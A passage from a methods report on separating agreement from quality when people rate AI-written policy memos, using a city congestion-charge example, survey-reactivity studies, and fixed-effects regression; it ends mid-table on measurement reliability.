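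A choice with a confidence rating is harder to convert to a score because confidence can mean two things. Suppose a rater chooses "yes, it will cut traffic" with a confidence of 70. If 70 is a probability, the score is +0.4. If it measures strength of feeling from none to complete, the natural score is +0.7. Some people evidently use the second meaning. Rahman and colleagues' judges chose between true and false, and a group of them reported confidence of 40 or less, which as a probability would mean they thought the other answer more likely. The city can avoid the ambiguity by asking for the probability directly, or by making 50 the lowest answer allowed and labelling it "pure guess".

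Counters in bins are easy to convert to a probability and a score, and one set of answers works for memos that make different claims. The rater in the example placed 17 of 20 counters on a fall of at least 5%, which gives *p* = 0.85 and a score of +0.7 for a memo that predicts one. For a memo that predicts a fall of at least 10%, the count is 13 and the score is +0.3, and for one that predicts a fall of more than 20%, the count is 4 and the score is −0.6. If the city had asked only whether traffic would fall, it would have given this rater the same high score for all three memos.

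The formula assumes that the AI states its claim as certain, but AI systems often hedge. If a memo gives an 80% chance that traffic will fall, Anna agrees with it exactly, but the formula still gives her +0.6. An analyst could instead use 1 − 2|*p* − *m*|, where *m* is the probability stated in the memo. This gives Anna +1, and it reduces to the original formula when the memo is certain (*m* = 1). But an undecided rater would score +0.4 with this memo, not zero, so the adjusted rating would no longer describe what an undecided rater thinks.

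### Recorded priors in two debate studies

Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues asked their judges for a verdict and a confidence rating both before and after the AI arguments. Each study compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people to find their judges, and classed people as sceptical if they believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The table gives the share of correct answers.

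| Study and format | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| | Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | Mainstream | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| | Sceptical | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | All | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | All | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Rahman and colleagues found that consultancy barely changed judges' overall accuracy, which went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Because they had recorded the judges' priors, they could also see that mainstream judges became less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate, and that these changes nearly cancelled out.

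They also split the consultancy sessions by whether the AI argued for the judge's first answer (an agreement score of +1) or against it (−1). Their figures imply that judges kept their first answer about 86% of the time when the AI agreed with them and about 40% of the time when it disagreed. This measures verdicts, not ratings, but it shows that one recorded choice per question is enough to make this kind of comparison.

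In Carro and colleagues' study, more confident judgments were more often correct. After the debates, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75. Judges who had been less confident beforehand improved by about four percentage points more than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judges' priors were weak because few people know much about the topics. The researchers note that subjects on which people hold strong beliefs, such as polarised politics, often have no objective answer. The city's question is of this kind, so its raters' priors may affect their judgments more than these judges' priors did.

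### Asking again after the advice

A second report shows whether the advice changed the rater's mind. Suppose Ben moves from 0.2 to 0.6 after reading memo A and rates it 6 out of 7. He initially doubted the memo's claim, so prior agreement with that claim can't explain the high rating, and the second report suggests that the evidence convinced him.

It is harder to learn anything from raters who already agreed with the advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, July 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 Americans saw photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information, here an AI system whose workings the participants didn't know.) Participants answered on a slider with no starting value, so that it wouldn't suggest an answer. An AI assistant then announced "More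 likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs, each with one belief from before the advice and one from after.

People changed their answers most when the assistant contradicted a strong belief, and less when they had been unsure. They hardly changed their answers when it confirmed a strong belief, partly because someone who starts at 0.98 has almost no room to go up. But Kovach and colleagues estimate that updating stopped well before that point. On average, people whose first answer was above about 0.62 did not react to "Over 21", and those below about 0.31 did not react to "Under 21". However, fewer than half of the participants individually met the test for such a cut-off.

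If raters respond to memos in the same way, it is no evidence against a memo when a supporter such as Anna keeps the same belief, but a shift in an opponent's belief is some evidence that the memo persuades. Memos contain arguments, though, which the assistant's announcements lacked, so a good memo might make even a supporter more certain. A memo can also persuade without being good. When Rahman and colleagues' AI argued for a false answer to judges who had begun with the right one, about half of those judges ended up wrong.

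The analyst should calculate the agreement score from the first report only. Using Ben's second report, 0.6, would change his agreement score with memo A from −0.6 to +0.2. The adjustment would then treat him as if he had agreed all along and remove credit the memo deserves for convincing him.

People may also repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Haaland and colleagues suggest changing the question's format the second time, or asking about a related outcome. Carro and colleagues used the second approach in one condition, where judges read a debate on one point and then answered a question about another point in the same topic. The city could ask about journey times after asking about car numbers, but then it couldn't subtract one answer from the other.

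### Party, profession and other stand-ins

The city may already know each rater's profession, and perhaps party membership. The analyst can use this information without collecting more data, even for ratings made years ago, and it cannot influence the rating as a question might. But, as with Koehler's mailing lists, some members don't share their group's usual view. Suppose 40 of the 100 raters are transport planners, of whom 32 support the charge and eight oppose it. If the analyst gives every planner the group's average agreement score with memo A, which is +0.6, the eight opponents get +0.6 when they should get −1.

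Raters in different professions also differ in more than their prior beliefs. Planners may be stricter about traffic forecasts because they know what a good one looks like, and comparing them with everyone else would mix that strictness with their support for the charge. Party has the same problem if, for example, one party's members trust official advice more. In their analysis of consultancy, Rahman and colleagues entered political stance and beliefs about COVID-19 as separate covariates.

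A direct question has problems too, since a partisan may answer out of party loyalty. But it classifies the eight planners correctly, and the city can ask it in under a minute. Profession and party are still worth recording, because they let the analyst check whether a difference between supporters and opponents is really a difference between planners and everyone else.

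## Does asking for the belief change the rating that follows?

A rater who has just told the city that the congestion charge is right may read memo A differently from a rater whom nobody asked. If so, the city changes the ratings by trying to explain them. This reactivity can take several forms, and some would do more harm than others. For a rater whom the city asked first, the equation becomes

rating = *s* + *k* × latent quality + (*b* + *d*) × agreement score + everything else

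*s* is a general shift towards higher or lower scores, *k* is how strongly the rater responds to quality, and *d* is the change in the effect of agreement. For a rater who was not asked for their belief, *s* and *d* are zero and *k* is one.

The shift *s* affects both memos equally, so it does not change which one scores higher. The change *d* does not affect the adjusted figures, because the analyst estimates *b* + *d* as one number from the same raters and removes all of it. Only *k* affects the gap between the memos. If their quality differs by half a point and *k* is 0.8, the adjusted figures will differ by 0.4, so the better memo still scores higher but by less.

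The city could therefore rank the memos correctly even if asking had distorted every rating. But *d* matters to anyone who wants to know how biased ordinary ratings are, or who applies the estimate to raters who weren't asked for their beliefs. The best available figure for *b*, nearly one point, comes from Deans-Browne and colleagues, who had participants rate each claim before reading an argument about it. That figure therefore describes only people who had recently stated a view.

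The adjusted figures are also less reliable if supporters and opponents react differently to being asked. Suppose that asking makes opponents rate memo A another 0.4 points lower and changes nothing else. Memo A's adjusted figure, which is midway between the two sides, would fall by 0.2 points solely because raters were asked about their beliefs.

### Possible causes

Asking for the belief first could increase the effect of agreement on the rating for several reasons. People like to appear consistent, so a rater who has just endorsed the charge may find it awkward to praise the memo against it. She may also read selectively, looking for passages that support her view. Or the question may simply bring her opinion to mind. Blackwell and colleagues (2025) give the example of people who, after stating their party, judge what they read next in a more partisan way.

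Anchoring on a number would look different. If the city used the same 1-to-7 scale to record support for the charge and then to rate the memos, a rater who had answered 7 might score both memos higher. This would raise even the rating of a memo she disagrees with, so it is not an agreement effect. Anchoring is a more obvious danger when the city asks for the same belief twice. Ben's first answer of 0.2 could keep his second answer low, making memo A seem less persuasive than it was.

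Other causes would reduce the effect of agreement. A rater who has to state her opinion and then reads one memo on each side may guess that the city is studying bias, and deliberately rate the opposing memo generously. The question may also prompt her to think about what she knows, which could make her a better judge of both memos, but she may instead use that extra thought to collect arguments for her own side.

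These causes can operate at once and partly cancel out, so only an experiment can show what asking does overall.

### Tests in survey research

Political scientists have studied a similar problem because they often ask people about a policy both before and after showing them something. Asking beforehand makes small changes much easier to detect, but it may also alter the second answer. To test this, researchers randomly assign some people to answer twice and others to answer only at the end, then compare how much the same material appears to affect each group's answers.

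Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six such comparisons. The two designs tended to give the same results, and asking twice made the estimates considerably more precise. In their study of genetically modified food, 40.5% of participants gave a different answer the second time, yet 58.8% said their attitude had stayed the same. Clifford and colleagues took this to mean that many people cannot remember their first answer well enough to repeat it.

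A much larger study then found that asking beforehand had a small effect. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) recruited three samples of American adults, 13,163 people in all. Each person took part in six experiments, answering twice in four of them and once in the other two. In one experiment, some participants learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised support for aid by 0.089 among members of the AmeriSpeak panel who answered only afterwards, and by 0.065 among those who had also answered beforehand.

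The table shows how much larger or smaller each effect was when people answered twice. AmeriSpeak recruits its members by random sampling, while people sign themselves up for Prolific and Lucid.

| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid (a fact about the budget) | −26.1% | −38.6% | −12.0% |
| Drug imports (which party is in favour) | −56.0% | −25.1% | −30.4% |
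| Genetically modified food (positive or negative framing) | −20.2% | −9.7% | −14.2% |
| Spending on poverty ("welfare" or "assistance to the poor") | −21.3% | −33.1% | −20.0% |
| Affirmative action (for women or racial minorities) | −17.3% | −43.2% | −15.0% |
| Methadone clinic (near or further away) | −10.8% | +76.5% | +7.6% |

Sixteen of the 18 effects shrank. The average reduction was 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. Only five of the 16 reductions were individually statistically significant, even with more than 4,000 people in each sample. Clifford and colleagues had far fewer participants and could easily have missed an effect of this size, so the two studies do not really contradict each other.

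The foreign aid, drug import and food experiments are the most relevant to the city, because participants answered a question, read some information and then answered again. All nine effects in these experiments shrank. In the other three experiments, participants who answered twice saw both versions of the question and may have compared them when giving their second answer.

Jordan and colleagues also asked participants in the first three experiments whether their views had changed since the earlier question. Of those whose answers had changed, half reported no change. The information had about 54% less effect among people who correctly reported whether they had changed, and only 2% less among people who did not. This is consistent with people remembering their first answer and trying to stay near it. But the researchers asked about change after the information had taken effect, and people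 who had received it were more likely to be wrong about whether they had changed. Sorting people by accuracy could therefore have produced some of this pattern, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge.

They still recommend asking twice in most studies, because doing so roughly halved the standard errors. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and about 400 people, the estimate was off by an average of 0.079 when people answered once and 0.052 when they answered twice. With about 1,600 people, the two designs did equally well. The city would probably gain less precision than this, because people's beliefs about the charge predict their ratings of memo A less closely than they predict those same beliefs ten minutes later.

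### Why one study found the opposite

McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found that asking people for their opinion before showing them an argument made the argument look more persuasive. They compared the hypothesis that people stick to their first answer ("opinion anchor") with the hypothesis that people take a repeated question as an invitation to change it ("opportunity to revise").

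In their first experiment, 1,969 participants gave opinions on statehood for Washington, D.C. Some read one argument, or none, and answered once. Others gave an opinion, read an argument and answered again, then read an argument for the opposite side and answered a third time. The argument that the city's residents pay federal taxes raised support by 5.6 percentage points among people who answered once and by 9.5 points among those who answered repeatedly. A reminder of corruption scandals lowered support by 2.2 points in the first group and 9.2 points in the second. Neither difference between the designs was significant at the 5% level, though the one for corruption came close (*p* = 0.07).

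The second experiment, with 2,002 participants, gave a clearer result. Almost everyone initially wanted the government to negotiate drug prices. An argument that this could limit access to new drugs reduced support by 23 points, to 72%, among people who answered once, and by more than 51 points, to 42%, among those who answered repeatedly. A campaign that used only the repeated questions would have concluded that one argument could turn a large majority into a minority.

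Timing doesn't seem to be the explanation, although McDonald and Hanmer repeated their question immediately. Jordan and colleagues randomly varied how much material came between the two answers, sometimes leaving none, and found that repeating a question did not exaggerate effects when the answers were close together. If anything, the effects shrank slightly more as the gap grew.

A better explanation may be that the researchers differed in how openly they invited people to reconsider. McDonald and Hanmer's participants answered the same question three times in a row, with a new argument before each repetition. Since they had already given their opinion of the policy, they could reasonably have thought the researchers wanted their reaction to the latest argument. Jordan and colleagues mixed their questions with several other topics and did not present a series of opposing arguments. The topics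 also differed. McDonald and Hanmer deliberately chose issues on which people had not yet formed firm opinions, and in the drug price experiment people with strong ideological views moved less than 40 points, compared with 50 to 60 for the rest. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time, so this explanation remains a guess.

The city's raters would differ from both groups. The city asks them directly what they think of the memo, so they do not have to express it through a question about the policy, which removes one reason for exaggerated changes. Pressure to be consistent could still influence them. In the survey experiments, that pressure keeps people from changing their opinions, but here it would encourage raters to praise the memo that supports the opinion they have just given, which would tend to increase *b*.

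Some survey studies come closer to testing *b* itself. They examine whether people's characteristics or attitudes change how they respond to a text, and whether the result depends on when researchers measure those characteristics or attitudes. Sheagley and Clifford found similar results whether they measured them immediately before the experiment or in an earlier survey. Albertson and Jessee likewise found that the placement of these questions made little difference in an experiment on question wording. Both results suggest that *d* may be small.

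Racial attitudes may be an exception. Christiani, Kelly and Morgan, in *Measuring racial attitudes pre-treatment in survey experiments*, point out that asking about them first could bring them to mind for everyone, including the comparison group. The text that follows would then seem to have less effect than it does. Similarly, if the question makes all raters think about their politics, those who read a neutral memo may react almost as politically as those who read a partisan one.

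### Commitment in the laboratory

*Decisions Reduce Sensitivity to Subsequent Information* (Bronfman and colleagues, 2015) reports laboratory experiments in which people judged streams of numbers or noisy visual displays. After making a choice partway through, people gave less weight to the evidence that followed. In the researchers' modelling, a loss of sensitivity to new evidence explained this better than a simple bias towards the chosen side.

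Talluri and colleagues (2018) reached a somewhat different conclusion in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*. People watched two displays of moving dots, one after the other. They chose a direction after the first, then estimated the average direction of both. They were more sensitive to the second display when it agreed with their choice.

A general loss of sensitivity would reduce *k* and bring the city's adjusted figures for good and bad memos closer together. Extra sensitivity to agreeable evidence would instead increase *b*, which the adjustment can largely remove. But judging dots takes seconds and nobody has a political stake in the answer, so we can't tell from either experiment how large the effect would be when someone reads a policy memo.

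Economists often ask players in a game what they expect their opponents to do, and they have a related worry that asking changes how people play. In Nyarko and Schotter's 2002 experiment, asking for beliefs did not noticeably change how people played a simple repeated game. Guerra and Zizzo found much the same in 2004 in a game about trust. But in 2010 Gächter and Renner found that people contributed more to a shared fund when the researchers paid them for accurate beliefs. The payment may therefore matter as well as the question, so a city that pays for priors should test both together.

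These players had to make a decision, and the belief questions were about what other people would do. A rater assessing a memo makes no such decision and may care much more about appearing consistent.

### Answering before the AI does

The experiments on AI advice are closer in subject, but most measure whether people follow the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. When they had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's, they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They also reported that its advice was less useful.

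This is one of the few results about how people evaluate advice, and it suggests that asking for the belief first could lower ratings. With only 19 participants, it is far from conclusive. The lower usefulness rating may also have been fair, because someone who has already worked out an answer has less need of advice, however good it is. The city could reduce this effect by asking raters how sound a memo's reasoning is instead of how much it helped them.

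*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's recommendation, including having them decide for themselves first. These methods reduced overreliance on the AI compared with showing explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. They were rating the experience of using the system, and the extra effort may have lowered their ratings. Raters who find it tiresome to state their priors might similarly give the memos lower ratings.

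In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) waited until the end to ask participants how accurate they expected an AI to be, because people sometimes adjust their actions to fit a belief they have reported. The 545 participants were asked to identify the honest contestant in transcripts of an old television game show. They guessed first, saw the AI's guess, and could then switch to it.

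They checked this choice with a smaller set of sessions, with 30 people for each combination of AI accuracy and information about it. In these sessions, participants answered the question before seeing the AI's guesses and earned $1.50 for a correct answer. Because the timing and the payment changed together, comparing these sessions with the main ones cannot separate their effects. All participants also made their own guess before seeing the AI's, so the experiment cannot show how that first guess affected the later decision. The debate studies by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues have the same limitation.

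No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters of AI policy advice to state a prior or not and then compared their ratings. The city would have to run this test itself.

### A test with the city's raters

In the simplest version, the analyst randomly assigns 50 of the 100 raters to state their priors before reading the memos, while the other 50 read the memos without stating their priors first. The analyst then compares the two groups' average ratings.

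This comparison detects a general shift well, but it can miss a large change in the effect of agreement. Suppose asking raises *b* from 1 to 1.2. Firm supporters' ratings of memo A then rise by 0.2 points, and firm opponents' ratings fall by 0.2. Since 70% of the panel are supporters, memo A's average rises by only 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08 points. In a panel with equal numbers on each side, the average would not change.

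To measure the change in *b*, the analyst needs to know what the unasked raters believed before they read the memos. One solution is to survey all 100 raters a few weeks earlier, then ask a random half again immediately before the ratings. The analyst calculates everyone's agreement scores from the earlier survey and estimates *b* separately for each half.

The analyst should measure belief the same way in both halves. Suppose the analyst used direct answers for the raters who were asked again, but inferred everyone else's view from their profession. If four-fifths of each profession held its usual view and the analyst assigned that view to every member, the estimate of *b* in the unasked half would be only 60% of its true value (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6). The analyst would find a much larger *b* among those who had been asked, and could attribute the difference to the question when it came only from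 better measurement.

The earlier survey also includes a question about the charge. If answering it still influences raters when they read the memos, the test will probably understate the effect of asking, because it will compare people who have answered twice with people who have answered once. A third group whom the city never asks would help. The analyst could not estimate *b* for that group without another source of priors, but could compare its average ratings with those of the other groups.

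The effect on *k* is easier to test because it doesn't require priors. The city could prepare a second version of memo A with the same conclusion but a serious flaw in its evidence, and randomly give each rater one version. The gap between the two versions' average ratings measures how strongly raters respond to quality. If the gap is smaller among raters who stated their priors first, the question has made them less responsive to quality.

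A panel of 100 is too small to detect a small change in *b* reliably. The city would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was about 0.65 points or more. This assumes that individual scores vary around the average for the rater's side with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, independently for the two memos, and that each half of the panel has 35 firm supporters and 15 firm opponents. Under the same assumptions, the city would need roughly 1,050 raters to detect a change of 0.2, which is about the proportion by which effects shrank in Jordan and colleagues' study. A developer with a large pool of raters could run a test of that size and perhaps publish the result for smaller organisations to use.

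The city should not treat a non-significant result as proof that asking is harmless. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, demonstrate the danger with data from Clifford and colleagues' experiment on "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". Participants saw both wordings, half in each order. If seeing one wording first influences the next answer more than seeing the other first does, the combined estimate is wrong by half the difference:

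combined estimate = true effect + *δ*/2

where *δ* is the difference between the two influences. Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of one group, which creates an error of 0.10 in an effect of about 0.28. The standard test for such a difference still found nothing significant, despite having 453 participants. They also show that researchers who combine the data whenever this test finds nothing usually end up with confidence intervals that are too narrow.

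The formula applies to the two memos because each rater's score for the memo read first may affect their score for the second. Random order solves this only if reading memo A first affects the rating of memo B as much as reading B first affects the rating of A. That might not hold if memo A is very persuasive. Each rater's score for the memo they read first doesn't have this problem, so the analyst can compare those scores separately.

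Liu and Zhang recommend working out how large the distortion would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If memo A's adjusted lead is 0.5 points, the city can ask whether *δ* could plausibly be as large as one point. The same approach works for reactivity to the first question. If only opponents became harsher towards memo A, they would have to lower their ratings of it by an extra point on average to hide a true lead of 0.5.

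### Ways to reduce the effect

Putting unrelated questions between the prior and the memos seems sensible, because raters may forget exactly what they said, but the evidence for this is weak. Jordan and colleagues placed up to 20 short items between the two answers, and each additional item reduced the effect of the information by about 1.4% of the average effect. Some of those items were repeated questions on other topics, which may have taught people what to expect, so the researchers don't put much weight on this result. They still advise using some unrelated material where there is room. Their surveys mostly took five to ten minutes, and the city's raters would in any case need several minutes to read a memo.

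Unrelated questions may help more if they are asked alongside the question about the charge. If the city asks for opinions on parking, buses, housing and the charge together, raters will find it harder to guess which answer matters. The extra questions take a few minutes, but they also make raters less likely to see the task as a test of bias.

A separate session gives raters more time to forget, but they may still remember. Blackwell and colleagues cite research in which some effects of earlier questions or messages lasted for weeks. Raters may also drop out between sessions, and some will change their minds. If a tenth of supporters and a tenth of opponents have switched sides by the time they read the memos, the estimate of *b* falls by a fifth. That is as large as the average distortion Jordan and colleagues found from asking in the same session, so a long delay could replace one error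 with another. Two or three weeks might be a reasonable compromise on an issue that is not in the news, although no experiment has established the best interval.

The form of the question may matter too. Bronfman and colleagues and Talluri and colleagues studied people who had chosen between categories, so asking for a probability may create less commitment than asking for a yes or no. This is plausible but untested for policy advice, and a rater who reports 95% has still clearly taken a side. If the city uses a slider, the slider should start blank, as it did in Kovach and colleagues' study. Bhattacharya and colleagues started theirs at 50, which could pull answers towards the middle. Raters should not see their earlier answer while they score the memos, since that would encourage them to give scores consistent with it.

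For a panel of 100, it is probably most practical to include the question about the charge among several others in the recruitment survey, and to ask for a probability. The city has to contact its raters then anyway, so a separate session adds little cost. If there is no time for that, asking on the same day is better than having no priors, as long as the city uses the resulting *b* only to adjust the ratings of the people it asked.

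## How does a regression separate agreement from quality?

Once the city has its raters' priors and their scores, an analyst can fit a regression, which chooses values for the unknown terms so that the predicted ratings come as close as possible to the actual ones. The basic model adds a term for each rater's leniency to the equation for the city's ratings:

rating = memo quality + rater leniency + *b* × agreement score + error

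Memo quality is a single number for each memo that applies to all raters. It is the analyst's estimate of latent quality, but it also includes anything else that affects all readers alike, such as a confident tone. Each rater also has a single leniency number, which applies to every memo. Leniency is severity with the sign reversed, so a rater with a leniency of −0.5 scores every memo half a point low. The agreement score depends on both the rater and the memo. The error term covers everything else, and the analyst has to assume that it is unrelated to the agreement score.

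Adding a point to every memo's quality and subtracting a point from every rater's leniency would leave the predictions unchanged, so analysts usually set the average leniency to zero. A memo's quality is then the rating it would get from a rater of average leniency whose agreement score was zero.

The model also assumes that every step from 1 to 7 is the same size and that *b* is the same for every rater. Rasch and item-response models need not make these assumptions. And *b* measures only how much agreement raises ratings, not whether prejudice or knowledge is the reason.

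*Bias in the Loop* (2025) included annotators' attitudes to AI in a regression to help explain how they handled AI-generated suggestions. Annotators with more negative attitudes corrected the suggestions more often and made more unnecessary corrections. More than half of the annotators had not taken the attitude survey, so the city should probably require people to answer its question about the charge before joining the panel.

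### The city's ratings

Suppose the raters give these average scores, and that everyone is firm, so each agreement score is +1 or −1.

| | Memo A (for) | Memo B (against) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 supporters | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 30 opponents | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| All 100 raters | 5.44 | 4.56 |

Memo A leads by 0.88 points in the raw averages. On memo A, supporters and opponents are two units of agreement apart and their scores differ by 1.2 points, so *b* is 0.6. Memo B gives the same figure. Both sides average 5.0 over the two memos, so neither is more lenient.

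Taking 0.6 from the supporters' score for memo A gives a quality of 5.2, and so does adding 0.6 to the opponents' score. For memo B, both calculations give 4.8. The adjusted gap is therefore 0.4 points. The other 0.48 came from the make-up of the panel, whose average agreement score is +0.4 with memo A and −0.4 with memo B:

adjusted gap = 0.88 − 0.8*b* = 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.40

Memo A still leads, but chance could now explain its lead. If individual scores vary as much as assumed earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap runs from about −0.05 to 0.85. The interval for the raw gap runs from about 0.46 to 1.30, well above zero.

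### Who has to score which memo

The analyst can estimate *b* only if raters with different priors score the same memo. If all 100 raters support the charge and give memo A 5.8 and memo B 4.2, the gap of 1.6 points equals the difference in quality plus 2*b*. If *b* is 0.6, memo A is better by 0.4. If *b* is 0.8, the memos are equally good, and if it is 1, memo B is better by 0.4. The ratings fit all three values equally well, and they still would with another thousand supporters.

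The city could take a value of *b* from other research, but the result would depend on which value it chose. For example, using the figure of nearly one point from Deans-Browne and colleagues' study would put memo B ahead.

If supporters scored only memo A and opponents only memo B, every agreement score would be +1, and the analyst would have no ratings from people who disagreed to compare. Raters also need to read memos with different conclusions. If every memo recommended the charge, supporters' agreement scores would always be +1 and opponents' −1, and the analyst could not tell whether supporters rated the memos higher because they agreed or because they were lenient.

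With both memos and both sides, the following sum isolates *b*:

5.8 − 4.2 + 5.4 − 4.6 = 2.4 = 4*b*

Each memo's quality and each side's leniency enter this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The sum follows a closed loop from supporters to memo A, to opponents, to memo B and back to supporters. *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation* (2026) proves that in models with two sets of terms, such as one for workers and one for firms, the comparisons that cancel both sets are exactly those built from such loops or from repeated observations of the same pair.

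Two memos are still too few to test whether *b* is the same for both. Suppose supporters had given memo A 6.2 and memo B 4.6, while opponents gave them 4.2 and 5.0. Two explanations fit these ratings equally well. Either *b* is 0.6 for both memos and supporters are 0.8 points more lenient than opponents, or both sides are equally lenient and *b* is 1.0 for memo A and 0.2 for memo B. The city could find out which is right by adding a memo on a subject that doesn't divide the two sides, because any difference between their scores for that memo would come from leniency.

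In a larger evaluation, each rater reads only some of the memos, so differences in leniency matter more. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 scored recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined in May and scored roughly half of every later batch, which alone would lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. The raw trend flattened, although the agent improved by an estimated 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

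Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because one reviewer scored every batch and the stricter reviewer also scored nine of them. They had to assume that each reviewer's severity stayed constant and that no reviewer was more likely than another to get difficult interviews. The city can satisfy the second assumption by assigning memos at random instead of letting raters choose.

If every rater scores every item, differences in leniency cancel without a statistical model. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but all four scored every submission, so no team gained or lost from having a strict rater. The city's 100 raters all read both memos, so their leniency also cancels, but the effect of agreeing with one memo more than the other does not.

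When no rater or memo links two parts of an evaluation, the analyst cannot compare them. If planners score memos A and B while economists score two other memos, higher scores from the economists may mean better memos or more generous economists. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) explains that the analyst has to set a separate zero point for each unconnected group. A single economist who also scored memo A would connect the groups, but the whole comparison would then depend on that person's scores.

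### Choosing a reference point

The adjusted figures describe how a neutral rater would score the memos. The analyst could instead report how a panel with equal numbers of firm supporters and opponents would score them, or how the people affected by the charge would.

If ratings rise in a straight line from opponents to supporters, a neutral rater and a balanced panel give the same figures, because zero is the midpoint. The affected population usually gives different figures. Suppose only 30% of the city's residents support the charge. With the same *b* and the same qualities, residents would rate memo B slightly higher, at 5.04 compared with 4.96 for memo A. This may help a city that wants to know how the public will receive each memo, but the comparison again depends on agreement, with residents' opinions replacing the panel's.

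The choice of reference point matters less when two memos recommend the same thing and *b* is the same for both, because changing the reference point then moves both scores equally. When *b* differs between the memos, the ranking can change. Suppose the city also receives memo C, which supports the charge in more moderate language, and recruits some undecided raters. Suppose too that raters on both sides are equally lenient.

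| | Memo A | Memo C |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Undecided raters | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Opponents | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Balanced panel | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Residents (30% support) | 4.96 | 5.22 |

*b* averages 0.6 for memo A and 0.2 for memo C across the range from opponents to supporters. Undecided raters prefer memo A by 0.3 points, a balanced panel prefers memo C by 0.1, and residents prefer memo C by 0.26. Memo A does well with everyone except its opponents, who dislike it much more than they dislike memo C.

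The neutral rater seems the most natural choice for judging the merit of advice, since the purpose is to remove the effect of agreement. But with few undecided raters, the analyst has to estimate the neutral score by drawing a straight line between the two sides, which would give memo A 5.2 when undecided people would actually give it 5.5. The balanced panel's figure doesn't rely on that line, because it averages the scores of people who read the memo. If the city has enough undecided raters to calculate both figures, it should report both when they differ.

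An analyst who fits one *b* to both memos would estimate it at about 0.4. On a panel of 70 supporters and 30 opponents, that would give adjusted scores of 5.28 for memo A and 5.22 for memo C. Fitting a separate *b* for each memo would give 5.2 and 5.3. The single value removes too little from memo A's score and too much from memo C's, so it wrongly ranks A above C.

Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, found a related problem in experiments that measure how beliefs affect actions by giving people information at random. When the effect differs between people, the usual estimate is a weighted average of their effects, and some common versions can give certain people negative weight. For three outcomes in one data set, versions without negative weights gave effects one-third to two-thirds as large. The city's regression is simpler,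 but its single *b* is also an average, so the analyst should check how much the effect varies between memos.

### When the prior is badly measured

Random error in the recorded priors makes the analyst underestimate *b*. Some raters with high recorded scores agree less than their scores suggest, and some with low scores agree more, so the two groups' ratings differ less than they would if the priors were recorded without error. Part of the agreement component therefore stays in the adjusted figures.

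The size of the problem depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in recorded scores that reflects real differences in belief. What matters here is the variation among raters of the same memo, because the regression compares those people. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to people's true beliefs, which statisticians call classical error, then

estimated *b* = reliability × true *b*

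If reliability is 0.7, an estimated *b* of 0.6 implies a true value of about 0.86. The errors average out in the panel's mean agreement scores, which stay at +0.4 and −0.4. The panel's make-up therefore accounts for 0.8 × 0.86 = 0.69 points of memo A's raw lead, and the true gap is only about 0.19. The analyst would have reported a gap of 0.40, about half of it due to agreement that the adjustment failed to remove.

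Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the same problem with ice cream. People buy more of it on hot days, and more people drown in swimming pools, so sales and deaths are correlated although neither causes the other. In their simulation of 120 days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the false relationship remained statistically significant after controlling for these ratings 92% of the time.

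A larger panel makes this kind of mistake more likely. In one of their calculations, with 30,000 people, a reliability of 0.8 and quite weak relationships between the variables, the false positive rate was 25% instead of the intended 5%.

Westfall and Yarkoni consider 0.40 fairly typical for a single question in psychology. A firm view on a local charge is probably more stable than that, but the city can't tell from one answer per rater. They recommend that researchers with only one measure repeat the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities. For the city, this gives:

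| Assumed reliability | True *b* | True gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
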